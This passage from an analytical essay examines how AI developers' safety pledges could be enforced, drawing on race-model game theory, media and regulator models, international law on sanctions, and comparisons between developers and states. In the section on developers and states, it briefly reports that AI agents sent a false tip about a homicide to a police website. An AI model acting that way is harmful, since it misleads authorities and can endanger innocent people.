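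In the worked example, the arrangement succeeds at p_r = 0.5 because developers do best by pledging and keeping their word, as long as ε is below 12.5. Two developers that do so get 51 − ε each. A developer that refuses to pledge gets 38.5, because pledgers work unsafely against anyone who refuses and so cannot be exploited. A developer that pledges and cheats would get 76.2 − ε if nobody punished it, but if the institution cuts the cheater's speed to 0.5, the cheater loses the prize and keeps at most 1.3 from the market.

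### What happens to unsafe work

Han and colleagues compare this system with one in which every developer can be punished for unsafe work, whether or not it has pledged. This second system can be read as a compulsory pledge. They plot the frequencies of unsafe work without listing the values, but the graphs are enough to compare the two systems by zone.

| Risk of disaster | Punishment for all unsafe work | Punishment only for broken pledges |
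|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe work is rare in much of the zone if punishing is cheap and effective | Open risk-takers dominate |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe work is common in much of the zone if punishing is inefficient | Unsafe work is less common, and punishers dominate the lower part of the zone; some cheats survive if punishing is inefficient |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work dominates | Safe work dominates |

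Pledges helped most in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At p_r = 0.6 they reduced unsafe work for most strengths of punishment, while at 0.75 and 0.9 safe work dominated with or without them. Punishment by the institution gave similar results to punishment by rivals. When the institution cut a cheat's speed by 0.5 instead of 1, over-regulation at low risk fell, but the sanction was also less effective in the dilemma zone.

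Punishing only those who pledged avoids over-regulation because developers do better by refusing to pledge when the risk, p_r, is low. Two faithful pledgers get 51 − ε regardless of p_r, and two developers who refuse get 77(1 − p_r). If ε is small, refusing gives the higher payoff when p_r is below about 0.34, which is almost exactly where the dilemma begins. The institution therefore doesn't need to estimate the risk, which is an advantage with a new technology.

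But "over-regulation" here has a narrow meaning. Two reckless developers win the same prize as two careful ones, only sooner, which counts as a gain because the paper averages payoffs over the rounds. The paper also counts only what the developers earn. At p_r = 0.2, two unsafe developers each get 61.6 per round, compared with 51 if both were safe, a combined gain of 21.2. If their recklessness imposed a larger expected loss than that on everyone else, the developers who openly take risks and escape sanctions under the pledge system would be doing net harm.

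*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, partly defends counting the developers' own losses, on the grounds that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That may be true of an AI system that goes wrong inside the company, but hardly of one that helps somebody make a virus.

Han and colleagues had released an earlier preprint with the same equations and main result, but they are more explicit about enforcement in the published version. There they call sanctions "essential" to the good outcomes and add that the institution would probably have to be international, since the racers may be. They also note that the zone where safe work spreads by itself disappears as the number of racers grows, presumably because a careful developer is then more likely to face at least one reckless rival.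 Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, so the two-developer version may overestimate how often safe work spreads without sanctions.

### Detection, severity and the reason to punish

The race model assumes that every broken pledge is detected. Suppose instead that the institution catches a cheat at the start of the race with some probability, and otherwise never does. At p_r = 0.5, a cheat facing an honest pledger gets 76.2 if it escapes and at most 1.3 if the institution cuts its speed to 0.5. Keeping the pledge yields 51, so the institution has to catch about one cheat in three to deter cheating. If the sanction only cuts the cheat's speed to 1, the cheat ties with its rival and gets 26, so the institution has to catch just over half of cheats.

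These detection rates may be achievable for a missing report, though probably not for a skipped internal test. They are this low because the sanction is so harsh. Few sanctions that bystanders can impose would slow a developer by two-thirds. Cutting off its supply of chips might, but a critical statement or a lost contract would not. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, which would slow it only if customers, staff or investors then left.

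A fine does not slow the race either, but it could make cheating unprofitable. In the example, the fine would have to exceed 25.2 per round, about a sixth of the prize, if the cheat was certain to pay it. If the cheat expected to be caught only one time in ten, the fine would have to be about 1.7 times the prize.

A bigger gap is the institution's motive. The bystanders in the previous section had to decide whether punishing was worthwhile, but the institution punishes automatically, and Han and colleagues leave minimising its costs to future work. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a later model of users and developers, also treats punishment as a given quantity and does not model regulators as players who adapt. Neither model can explain why a government would confront a developer that had broken its word.

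Punishment by rivals does have a drawback in the model. While nobody cheats, pledgers who don't punish can become common by chance, much as vengefulness faded in Axelrod's second game. The long-run frequencies already include this effect, and punishers still dominate the lower part of the dilemma zone.

In the modelled race, the threat of punishment for breaking a pledge doesn't deter developers from making one. Pledgers work unsafely against anyone who refuses, so refusing gains a developer nothing. Signatories to the Seoul commitments, however, are supposed to keep their promises whatever their rivals do. If pledgers in the example worked safely against everyone, a developer that stayed out would get 76.2 and a rival that kept its pledge would get 0.6, so nobody would have a reason to join. A real company might still sign to please its government or head off regulation, but if those benefits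 are small, even a modest sanction could deter it. It could also revise its promise later, which developers in the model cannot do.

Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, studied how a third-party institution should spend a limited budget. They modelled two firms that do better by adopting different technologies, rather than an AI race. The firms can commit in advance to do so, with the firm that gets the more profitable technology compensating the other. The institution can reward firms for joining the agreement, reward those that comply or punish those that don't. Rewards for compliance produced more coordination than punishment at every budget tested, and the advantage was especially clear when the budget was small. Ogbo and colleagues relate this to earlier research in which sanctions deterred people from participating when compliance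 was uncertain.

That comparison somewhat understates the case for punishment. An institution that pays rewards has to pay every firm that complies, while one that punishes spends money only when a firm cheats. Paying some of the world's richest companies for keeping their promises would also be politically awkward.

A laboratory experiment casts doubt on the more basic assumption that a higher private risk makes racers more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race where unsafe work was again 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Choosing unsafe work more often raised a participant's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

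There was no significant difference between 60% and 90% in how often participants chose unsafe work. The zones suggest that people would behave very differently at those two percentages, although the boundaries do not carry over exactly to a game with different rules. The best predictor of whether a participant chose unsafe work was whether the rival had just done so. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically weaker. Both findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

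This experiment provides little direct evidence about how a company would respond to a fine, because nobody in it could pledge or punish, and the participants were individuals with small stakes. It does give some support to the idea that racers act recklessly in response to reckless rivals. It also suggests a danger in sanctions that slow a developer down, because a developer that falls behind may cut more corners to catch up.

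### When watchdogs have to pay

Some later models give the watchdogs interests of their own. In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, users rely on "commentators", meaning journalists and other opinion leaders, to tell them whether a product is safe. A commentator can pay an amount c_I to investigate a developer and get the answer right. One that doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation improves its reputation by b_I, and a wrong one damages it by c_w. If a share y of users follow recommendations, investigating is worthwhile only when

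y p_w (b_I + c_w) > c_I

If all users listen and an uninformed commentator is wrong half the time, the combined reputational stakes (b_I + c_w) have to be more than 10 when an investigation costs 5, but only more than 1 when it costs 0.5. In the simulations with an investigation cost of 5, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when the stakes were low.

Good journalism also removed the regulators' incentive to regulate effectively. Balabanova and colleagues assume that a regulator gains from catching an unsafe developer only if users have adopted the product. Once commentators expose unsafe products, users avoid them, and the regulator gains nothing by catching their developers. Even if every developer were unsafe and no commentator investigated, the regulator would at best break even under the main settings, because its expected gain would be 0.5 and effective regulation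 also costs 0.5.

Regulators have more reason to enforce the rules if commentators investigate them instead of the developers. Users then adopt AI only if they hear that the regulator is doing its job, and the regulator benefits from adoption, for example through taxes on sales. A state in which everyone behaves well is stable if three conditions hold: the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on regulating, the punishment for unsafe work exceeds the cost of safety, and commentators have enough reputation at stake to justify investigating. But this arrangement depends on users refusing products from a poorly regulated industry, and a regulator that gains from sales may not want to discourage those sales.

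*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator, leaving the loss of customers as the only sanction. Users can pay for reliable reporting, follow a free source that is right half the time, trust every product or trust none. The paper mentions one case in which publicity worked, when Google adjusted its AI search answers after a viral post about one that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce.

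In the simulations, reliable media often led developers to work safely, but usually in cycles. Users follow the good reporting, developers respond by working safely, and users then stop paying for information that seems unnecessary. Unsafe developers return and the cycle starts again. In one of the paper's examples, reports are 90% accurate and cost 0.05, and the user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Paying for reports then stops being worthwhile once about 88% of developers are safe, while the other 12% are still unsafe.

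The cycle doesn't always start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million combinations of starting behaviour, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user willing to adopt anything. That state may not be permanent, because simulations with random changes of strategy left it.

Both media models are about products that harm the people who use them. Users who pay for a report are protecting themselves, so they are closer to second parties than to bystanders. Most of the Seoul promises, however, concern dangers to the general public. A customer who is happy with a chatbot gains little by paying to learn whether its developer skipped testing whether it would help with biological weapons. The same review of race models lists how public scandals change developers' incentives as an open question.

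## When do states punish breaches that did not harm them?

In the models of norms, a bystander can punish whenever it is willing to bear the loss. A government must also consider whether international law allows the punishment, because some of the most painful penalties, such as suspending a trade agreement, would break its own promises to the offender.

### What the law permits

The main written statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts who codify and develop international law for the United Nations. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

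Under Article 42, a state is injured if the offender owed the obligation to it individually, as when one of two parties to an aviation agreement bans the other's airline. If the offender owed the obligation to a group of states or to the whole international community, a state is injured only if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes every other state's position with regard to keeping the obligation. An oil spill at sea might specially affect the country whose beaches it reaches. If one party to a disarmament treaty secretly rearmed, it would injure all the others, since each disarmed on the understanding that the rest would too.

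Under Article 48, a state that is not injured may still hold the offender responsible if the offender owed the obligation to a group that includes that state and the obligation protects a collective interest of the group. It may also do so if the offender owed the obligation to the international community as a whole, as with the ban on genocide. The state can demand that the offender stop, give assurances that it will not repeat the breach, and make reparation to the injured state or to the people whom the obligation protects, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

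The articles require, rather than merely permit, states to respond to the gravest breaches. Under Article 41, states must cooperate by lawful means to end any serious breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no state can contract out of. They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it. This amounts to a legal metanorm, but the duty to cooperate assigns no task to any particular state, so each can leave the work to the others.

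### The dispute over countermeasures

A right to complain has little effect if the offender can ignore the complaint. The articles also allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the offender but which the offender's own breach excuses.

An injured state may take countermeasures only to make the offender comply, and the measures must be temporary, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The state must first call on the offender to comply and, except in urgent cases, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. If the supposed breach turns out not to have been one, the state that took countermeasures has itself acted unlawfully.

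These conditions are written for injured states. Article 54 adds only that they do not affect an uninjured state's right to take "lawful measures", without specifying which measures are lawful. The International Law Commission (2001) left this vague deliberately, explaining in its draft commentary that it had avoided the word "countermeasures" so as not to take sides. It described state practice as sparse and found "no clearly recognised entitlement" for uninjured states to take countermeasures in the collective interest.

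The commentary lists six cases in which states took action without claiming that the breach had injured them individually.

| Occasion | What the uninjured states did | Agreement that stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide in Uganda, 1978 | The United States banned imports and restricted exports | None named |
| Martial law in Poland, 1981 | The United States and five European countries suspended the Polish airline's landing rights; the United States also suspended the Soviet airline's | Aviation treaties |
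| Argentina's seizure of part of the Falkland Islands, 1982 | European Community members, Australia, New Zealand and Canada adopted trade sanctions | The world trade agreement of the time (GATT) and two European trade agreements |
| Apartheid in South Africa, 1986 | The United States suspended the South African airline's landing rights | A 1947 aviation agreement |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | European Community members and the United States imposed trade embargoes and froze Iraqi assets | None named |
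| The humanitarian crisis in Kosovo, 1998 | European Community members froze Yugoslav funds and banned flights | Aviation agreements with Germany, France, Britain and others |

These states broke treaties with the offender and evidently thought they were entitled to, which supporters of a right to take countermeasures can cite as evidence. But nearly all of them were Western, and governments in similar situations often relied on other justifications, presumably because they were not confident that they had such a right. When the Netherlands suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982, after a crackdown on the opposition there, it argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which is a separate ground for suspending a treaty. European Community members used the same argument against Yugoslavia in 1991. In 1998 Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their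 aviation agreement required, but then stopped the flights at once, saying that President Milošević's government had forfeited its right to notice "on moral and political grounds" because of his record.

In the cases with a clear main victim, such as Britain in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990, other states acted at the victim's request and on its behalf. When a government abuses its own citizens, there may be no injured state to request help.

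*Creating and contesting hierarchy* (Hofer, 2020) reports that sanctions by states that a violation injured only indirectly have grown over recent decades, with the United States and the European Union the most active. Two large groups of mostly developing countries, the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, regularly object to these sanctions at the United Nations. They conditionally accept sanctions by the UN Security Council, and by regional organisations against their own members, presumably because a state consents to such sanctions when it joins. They generally object to a few powerful states appointing themselves enforcers, rather than to the norm that the sanctions are supposed to uphold.

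Newer sanctions laws may gradually change the legal position on third-party countermeasures. In 2016 the United States passed a law that allows it to sanction people responsible for severe human rights abuses abroad. *The sanctioner's dilemma* (Bagnoli, 2025) counts 35 countries that have since adopted similar laws, and suggests that these laws are arguably helping to create a customary right to third-party countermeasures. However, if freezing a foreign official's bank account breaks no obligation to the official's country, a state needs no such right to do it, and the freeze is weak evidence that the right exists.

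### Retorsion and the non-binding pledge

Retorsion is an act that is unfriendly but lawful. The International Law Commission lists limiting diplomatic relations, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid as examples. These acts count as retorsion only if the state taking them has not promised the target that it would refrain from them. An uninjured state has as much right to take them as an injured one, and neither needs to prove a breach.

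A state that breaks a non-binding pledge does not commit an internationally wrongful act, because Article 2 requires the breach of an international obligation and Article 13 requires that the obligation bind the state at the time. Other states therefore may not take countermeasures against it, even if the broken pledge has badly harmed them. They can respond only with retorsion.

Suppose a country makes a non-binding pledge to stop hunting an endangered whale, then resumes the hunt. A second country gives the first voluntary aid and has an aviation treaty with it. The second country may cut the aid and recall its ambassador, but it may not breach the treaty by grounding the first country's airline. If the hunt instead broke a binding treaty that protected whales as a collective interest of its members, and the second country were a member, it could formally demand that the hunt stop. Grounding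 the airline might then be lawful too, but whether uninjured states may take countermeasures is disputed.

A state's existing promises to the offender limit what it can do by retorsion. The 1982 ban on imports from Argentina conflicted with GATT unless the national security exception applied, which other members disputed. Close trading partners have the most benefits to withdraw from one another, but they have usually also signed the most agreements against doing so.

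It is not always obvious whether a promise is binding. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself simply by announcing in public that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked at whether France had intended to be bound, so a government that labels its pledge political or voluntary is unlikely to be bound by it.

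### How often states impose sanctions

*Punishing the violators?* (Erickson 2019) provides the most direct evidence on when states use economic penalties to uphold security norms. It compares the use of general economic sanctions and arms embargoes with four kinds of violation: severe human rights abuse, armed conflict, nuclear weapons development and support for terrorist organisations.

Her unit of analysis is the dyad-year, one pair of countries in one year. France as a possible sanctioner and Sudan as a possible target count as one dyad-year in 1995 and another in 1996. General sanctions were present in 7,532 of 54,555 dyad-years (13.8%) between 1990 and 2005, and arms embargoes in 7,407 of 86,106 (8.6%) between 1990 and 2010. The possible sanctioners in the embargo data are 22 large arms exporters, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain.

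The totals behind these percentages include pairs in which the possible target had done nothing wrong, so the percentages are not the share of violations that states punish. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dyad-years, 138 have sanctions, all in response to violations. Sanctions would follow about a third of violations if targets had committed them in 400 dyad-years, and over nine-tenths if they had done so in 150. Long and widely supported sanctions also weigh heavily in the count. An embargo that all 22 exporters kept up against one country for ten years would add 220 dyad-years.

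All four kinds of violation tended to attract sanctions. For human rights, Erickson used a scale that grades countries from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. The results were substantively the same when she used the grades from Amnesty's reports. This check matters because American officials write the State Department reports and also help to decide on sanctions, so those grades might simply reflect American policy.

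Even so, sanctions were infrequent compared with violations, partly because of relationships between states. Erickson considered ties such as trade, arms sales and military alliances, and concluded that a valued relationship with the violator seems to be an accepted reason for a state to limit punishment that would harm its own interests. In her view, the international metanorm may itself allow for this, so that other states do not expect a government to sacrifice an important partner for a norm. One exception is Germany, which imposed a few brief arms embargoes on Turkey, a NATO ally, over human rights in the 1990s, but did so under domestic political pressure.

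It is hard to tell from sanctions data whether other states excuse this leniency. A government might spare an ally because nobody expects it to act, or because it fears losing the ally more than it fears criticism. In the earlier inequality, the penalty for silence (m) is close to zero in the first case, and positive but smaller than the cost of punishing (k) in the second. Records of who criticised whom for failing to impose sanctions would help distinguish the two cases. If governments often criticise one another for selling arms to abusive allies, then other states do not accept a valued relationship as an excuse.

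### Regional bodies, criticism and signals

Enforcement can also fail because other states are unsure what happened. Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010) attributes regional organisations' uneven enforcement of democratic norms to the competing geopolitical interests of member states and uncertainty about the nature and extent of violations. A coup is obvious, but a government that manipulates an election can blame bad weather or incompetent clerks. Election observers reduce this uncertainty by documenting irregularities. They do much less about competing interests, since a neighbour that needs the offender's support may know about the fraud and still say nothing.

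In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns commenting on each other's human rights records. They found that governments criticise both friends and rivals, but raise sensitive subjects with rivals and safer ones with friends. A government might, for instance, press a rival about political prisoners and an ally about school attendance. Counting its criticisms would make it look more even-handed than it is. The finding also suggests that the burden of imposing a sanction only partly explains leniency, because a UN recommendation burdens the government making it about as little as any sanction could, and relationships still influence it.

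Governments sometimes impose sanctions they know will achieve little. Hofer quotes a 2012 New Zealand government paper acknowledging that sanctions by a small, remote country would have limited success in imposing significant costs. The paper still recommended new powers to impose them, so that New Zealand could show its commitment and act together with its security partners. Hofer also cites research finding that Canada's sanctions failed to influence their targets' behaviour and at best signalled support for allies.

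Both countries had almost no chance of stopping the violation (q), so they must have acted for the sake of their standing among allies (r) or from fear of looking like free riders (m). According to Hofer, like-minded countries appear to expect one another to respond to international crises. A metanorm may therefore exist within this group even if it is weak worldwide. Outside the group, the same sanction can damage the reputation of the government that imposes it, because many former colonies see it as a claim to superior rank.

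Condemnation without a material penalty might also have some effect. Baciu (2025), in *Norm expressivism and punishment in International Relations*, interpreted speeches that delegates gave at the United Nations in the 13 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. She argues that such statements can reinforce the legal order even when no prosecution follows, because they record that a state broke the law and assign responsibility for it, and may prepare the way for later trials. The speeches plausibly add to institutional memory, but interpreting them cannot show that any government behaved better because of them, and Russia continued the war.

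### The sanctioners' dilemma

States as a group benefit when one of them punishes a violation, but the punishing state loses trade, influence or a partner. In *The rational enforcement of international law*, Thompson (2009) calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. It is the second-order free-riding problem applied to governments.

Bagnoli says the dilemma arises when the losses from sanctioning a state seem prohibitive. Her examples show that losses to others matter as well as the sanctioner's own. The offender may be so important that global cooperation would suffer without it, or the sanctions may cause humanitarian harm, in which case even a selfless government would hesitate. She thinks the usual analysis, in which self-interest outweighs the moral reasons for sanctions, is incomplete because people, and perhaps states, can act on principle against their interests. This would be hard to prove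 from a state's behaviour, because a government that punishes at a loss may be acting on principle or trying to improve its reputation.

Countries that keep trading with the offender make the dilemma worse. Sanctioned states can usually get what they need from outsiders willing to engage in "sanctions busting", according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022). Wei argues in *Opening New Doors* that a government may decide not to impose sanctions at all if it expects other countries to replace the lost trade.

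According to Wei, any country that offers the target an alternative reduces the harm that the sanction can do. If that country is a rival of the sanctioner, the sanctioner also loses because its rival gains influence over the target.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government would gain 20 if the offender changed its behaviour, and would lose 5 by imposing an embargo with a 40% chance of success. The expected gain is 8, so the embargo is worthwhile. If a third country stands ready to replace half the lost trade and the chance of success falls to 20%, the expected gain drops to 4 and the embargo is no longer worthwhile. If the third country is also a rival whose new influence would harm the government by another 2, the total loss rises to 7.

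The government could threaten to punish the third country as well. If that cost 2 and kept the third country out, the chance of success would return to 40%, and the government would expect to gain 8 at a total cost of 7. But if the issue were worth only 15 to the government, the expected gain would be 6, which is more than the embargo alone would cost (5) but less than the embargo and the threat together (7). This is consistent with Wei, who expects governments to impose and enforce sanctions more readily on issues that matter more to them. A government will often care less about a norm that protects foreigners from their own rulers than about one that protects its own security.

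Wei's leading example is the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The United States sanctioned some individual Saudis, but the White House vetoed a bill to suspend arms sales to the kingdom, and Wei attributes this partly to concern that Saudi Arabia would turn to Russia or China. President Biden suspended the sales in 2021 for a review, but that September the State Department approved up to $500 million in military support services. In another example, European Union members imposed financial sanctions on Turkey over gas drilling in waters claimed by Cyprus, while Germany, Spain and France kept selling it arms.

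These cases cannot show how much the third countries mattered, because the United States also valued Saudi Arabia as a partner against terrorism and might have spared it even if no one else had weapons to sell. A survey that Wei cites is more informative because it varied the alternatives open to the country receiving aid. Japanese respondents were less willing to halt aid when a state with competing security interests was waiting to take Japan's place. But the respondents were members of the public, who do not decide whether to halt aid.

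If Wei is right, studies of sanctions busting miss many of the cases in which it mattered most, because governments would not impose sanctions when a strategic rival was certain to help the target. The sanctions they did impose would tend to be ones they expected to withstand such help or imposed mainly for show.

### Does rare punishment mean that the norms are weak?

The evidence so far suggests that governments punish selectively, spare their friends and sometimes don't try to punish at all. Thompson divides research on why states obey international law into instrumentalist and norm-based explanations. Each offers one of the two main reasons to be less pessimistic about what the evidence means for compliance, but the two reasons conflict.

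Instrumentalists reply that a successful threat prevents the breach, so there is nothing to punish. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions have rarely stopped an existing nuclear weapons programme but have deterred other states from starting one. Congress made the threat credible with legislation in the late 1970s, which gave states that depended on the United States for trade or protection a strong reason to hold back. The states that went ahead tended to be isolated and have little to lose, so they were also the least likely to give in once sanctioned.

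The record of sanctions could be misleading. Suppose 40 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 30 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters those 30. The other ten proceed, are sanctioned and refuse to stop. A researcher who studied only the sanctions imposed would count ten failures and no successes, although the threat had prevented three-quarters of the violations.

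Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the norm-based reply in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that states generally tend to keep their agreements. States do so because they negotiate treaties that suit their interests, because following an established rule saves them from recalculating every decision, and because officials feel obliged to keep their country's promises. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change requires. They conclude that clearer rules, more openness and technical help will generally do more good than punishment.

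Erickson leans towards this second view. Violations of the norms she studied remained rare even though sanctions were infrequent, which suggested to her that something other than the threat of material punishment encourages compliance. Staying on good terms with an offender may even help, because it lets a government keep trying to persuade the offender to comply. Leniency towards friends would then be a way to uphold norms as well as a failure to enforce them, provided that the lenient government uses its influence.

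Violations and punishments would be rare under either view, so their overall frequency cannot settle the argument. The two views lead to different predictions about who breaks the rules and when. If deterrence explains compliance, compliance should fall when the threat of sanctions becomes less credible, especially among the states with the most to lose from them. If Chayes and Chayes are right, a weaker threat should make little difference, and breaches should cluster where the text is unclear or where governments lack the money and staff to comply. Helping those governments, without any new threat, should then reduce breaches.

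Miller's comparison of dependent and independent states goes some way towards such a test, but he acknowledges that states dependent on the United States are also more likely to be sensitive to norms it promotes, so vulnerability may not fully explain their behaviour. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, only a few years before the American legislation, and could partly explain a fall in new weapons programmes. The most useful evidence would come from changes in the threat that had nothing to do with the target, such as a new law or a change of priorities in Washington, together with records of what leaders discussed when deciding whether to go ahead.

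Pakistan is an example of how such a change can happen, though one case settles little. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1979, but waived the restriction in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan. Pakistan continued its programme. This would be expected if an important partner can rely on being spared, but the programme had begun before the cut-off, and Miller's argument implies that sanctions seldom stop a programme once it is under way.

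In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged Chayes and Chayes, arguing that high compliance may simply mean that states sign agreements that require little of them. States need no enforcement to do what they would have done anyway. Testing this objection would require comparing each state's compliance with what it would have done without the agreement, and checking whether states still comply without punishment when an agreement requires a burdensome change.

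Each reply may be right about a different norm. The United States wrote penalties for nuclear proliferation into law and cared about the issue for its own security, so potential violators had reason to believe it would impose them. Governments have seen many others abuse their own citizens without facing sanctions, so if most still refrain, fear of punishment by other states is unlikely to be the main reason.

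## How do AI developers differ from states, and how does that change governments' incentives?

A government can punish an AI developer that does business in its territory in ways that it cannot punish another government. If the law allows it, the government can send police to the developer's offices, fine the company, or prosecute its executives. Developers therefore seem easier to punish than states, although the government with the most power over a developer usually also has the most to lose by punishing it.

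### Developers and states compared

| Feature | States | AI developers | Effect on sanctions against developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal superior | Almost none; the UN Security Council can impose measures, but any of its five permanent members can veto them | The home government and, to a lesser extent, every government in whose territory the developer does business | Easier for those governments; harder for others if the home government protects the developer |
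| Number of actors | Nearly 200 | Sixteen first signed the Seoul commitments, and six companies signed the 2026 accord | Easier to keep track of offenders; harder to do without any one of them |
| Freedom to rewrite the promise | Amending a treaty takes other parties' agreement, and leaving one usually takes notice | A developer can rewrite its own policy alone | Harder, because the developer can revise a promise before breaking it |
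| Visibility of conduct | Satellites, inspectors and journalists can observe a good deal | Most of it happens on private computers | Harder, except where the promise is to publish something |
| Speed of events | Occupations and weapons programmes usually last for years | A new model can replace the old one within weeks | Harder, because a slow sanction arrives too late |
| Dependence on suppliers and customers | States can tax, borrow and produce much of what they need | Developers need chips, electricity, investors and paying customers | Easier, because many parties can withdraw something the developer needs |
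| Moving or changing owner | A state cannot move, and a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties | A developer can shift work abroad, or sell itself to a buyer that made no promise | Harder |
| Personal liability of leaders | Serving heads of state are generally immune from prosecution in foreign courts | Executives have no such immunity | Easier, because a sanction can reach the person who made the decision |

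Personal liability also weakens a common objection to sanctions on states, that they harm people who had no say in the breach. A fine on a company or its chief executive does much less harm to such people, although customers and junior staff may still suffer.

It is easier to keep track of who has cheated among a dozen AI developers than in a large community of strangers. But a government with only three suppliers of a technology it considers vital will hesitate to punish one if that could mean losing it.

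A developer's freedom to rewrite its promises is probably its best protection against enforcement. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that Google officially dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, and notes that a company that withdraws such a promise may face no repercussions. A country leaving a treaty, by contrast, usually has to give notice, which gives the other members time to respond.

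Outsiders often learn of a breach only because the developer reports it. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. In the same story, David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". If he is right and governments take six months to agree on a sanction, the company may already have replaced the model involved.

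The threat to move abroad is harder to assess. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, describes most states as wary of regulating too aggressively in case they drive innovation elsewhere. A company can easily decline to open an office or launch a product in a small country, but moving its headquarters is much harder because it would have to bring its staff and would come under another government's power.

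### How a home government can compel or shield

A developer's home government has more power than any other third party to make the developer keep its commitments. It can demand documents, impose fines and cancel contracts. It also has the most power to protect the developer from other enforcers. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at preventing US states from regulating AI, on the grounds that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. If a foreign government fined an American developer, the US government could respond with tariffs or a diplomatic protest.

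Rivalry with China gives the United States a reason to shield its developers. In the race model of Han and colleagues, punishment slows a developer that cheats, and the punishing institution has no stake in who wins, but the US government has a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would gain 20 by stopping a breach and lose 5 in economic growth by slowing the developer. The net gain of 15 makes punishment worthwhile, unless the delay also lets a Chinese competitor take the lead, which the government counts as a loss of 18. This is the problem Wei describes, in which a rival benefits from a sanction, except that here the target is a domestic company. A fine that took the developer's money without slowing its research would avoid most of this loss, so rivalry is a weaker argument against fines than against halting a training run.

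Economic growth is the second reason. KSL's report describes a technology sector that kept driving growth during a year when its companies disclosed repeated cyberattacks involving their models. Trump has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", meaning AI and data centres.

The US government also buys from AI developers. Kyle Stanford of PitchBook, a market intelligence firm, told investors in October 2026 that the United States was allocating $1 trillion to defence, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. Officials can punish a developer without a new law by buying from a competitor, but procurement also makes the armed forces depend on companies the government might have to punish.

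Trump's administration had leaned towards shielding developers from the start. On the first day of his second term, he repealed a Biden order partly meant to guard against AI risks, and his administration later cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. After the signing of the 308-word accord of 29 September, he told reporters, "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." When KSL's story appeared in October, the White House had not directly answered questions about how it would check that the companies complied.

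The administration did care about some of the companies' conduct. After Anthropic's disclosure about the police website, the White House said that notifying the authorities and fixing the problem was "not optional" and a national security obligation. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers. Trump put its chairman on a new "Super Intelligence Force", though he described the group's purpose as keeping the United States dominant in AI.

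One can defend this restraint. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write before anyone knows which practices work, and that airlines adopted voluntary safety standards that later formed the basis of formal regulation. But he thinks this path may be too slow for AI, and he expects that voluntary promises will eventually need binding rules behind them. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that self-regulation had consistently failed, and that the new accord lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the Biden-era commitments included.

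China has been more willing to hurt its own technology companies. According to Just Security, a campaign between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their share values and left the internet company Alibaba broken into six entities, losses that Washington or Brussels might have refused to accept. The campaign is good evidence of Beijing's power over its companies, and it suggests that a company's threat to move abroad would not deter the government. It is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat broken safety promises, because it ended before Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the first Seoul signatories, had made one. Beijing also has the same reason as Washington not to slow its developers in a race. At most, one can infer that if the Chinese government did decide to punish a developer, the company would have fewer ways to resist than an American one, which can take its government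 to court.

### What other governments could do

*The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a mismatch in which those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using it, and vice versa. Australia after the Medicare incident had a strong interest but little leverage. However, governments outside the United States and China have different kinds of leverage.

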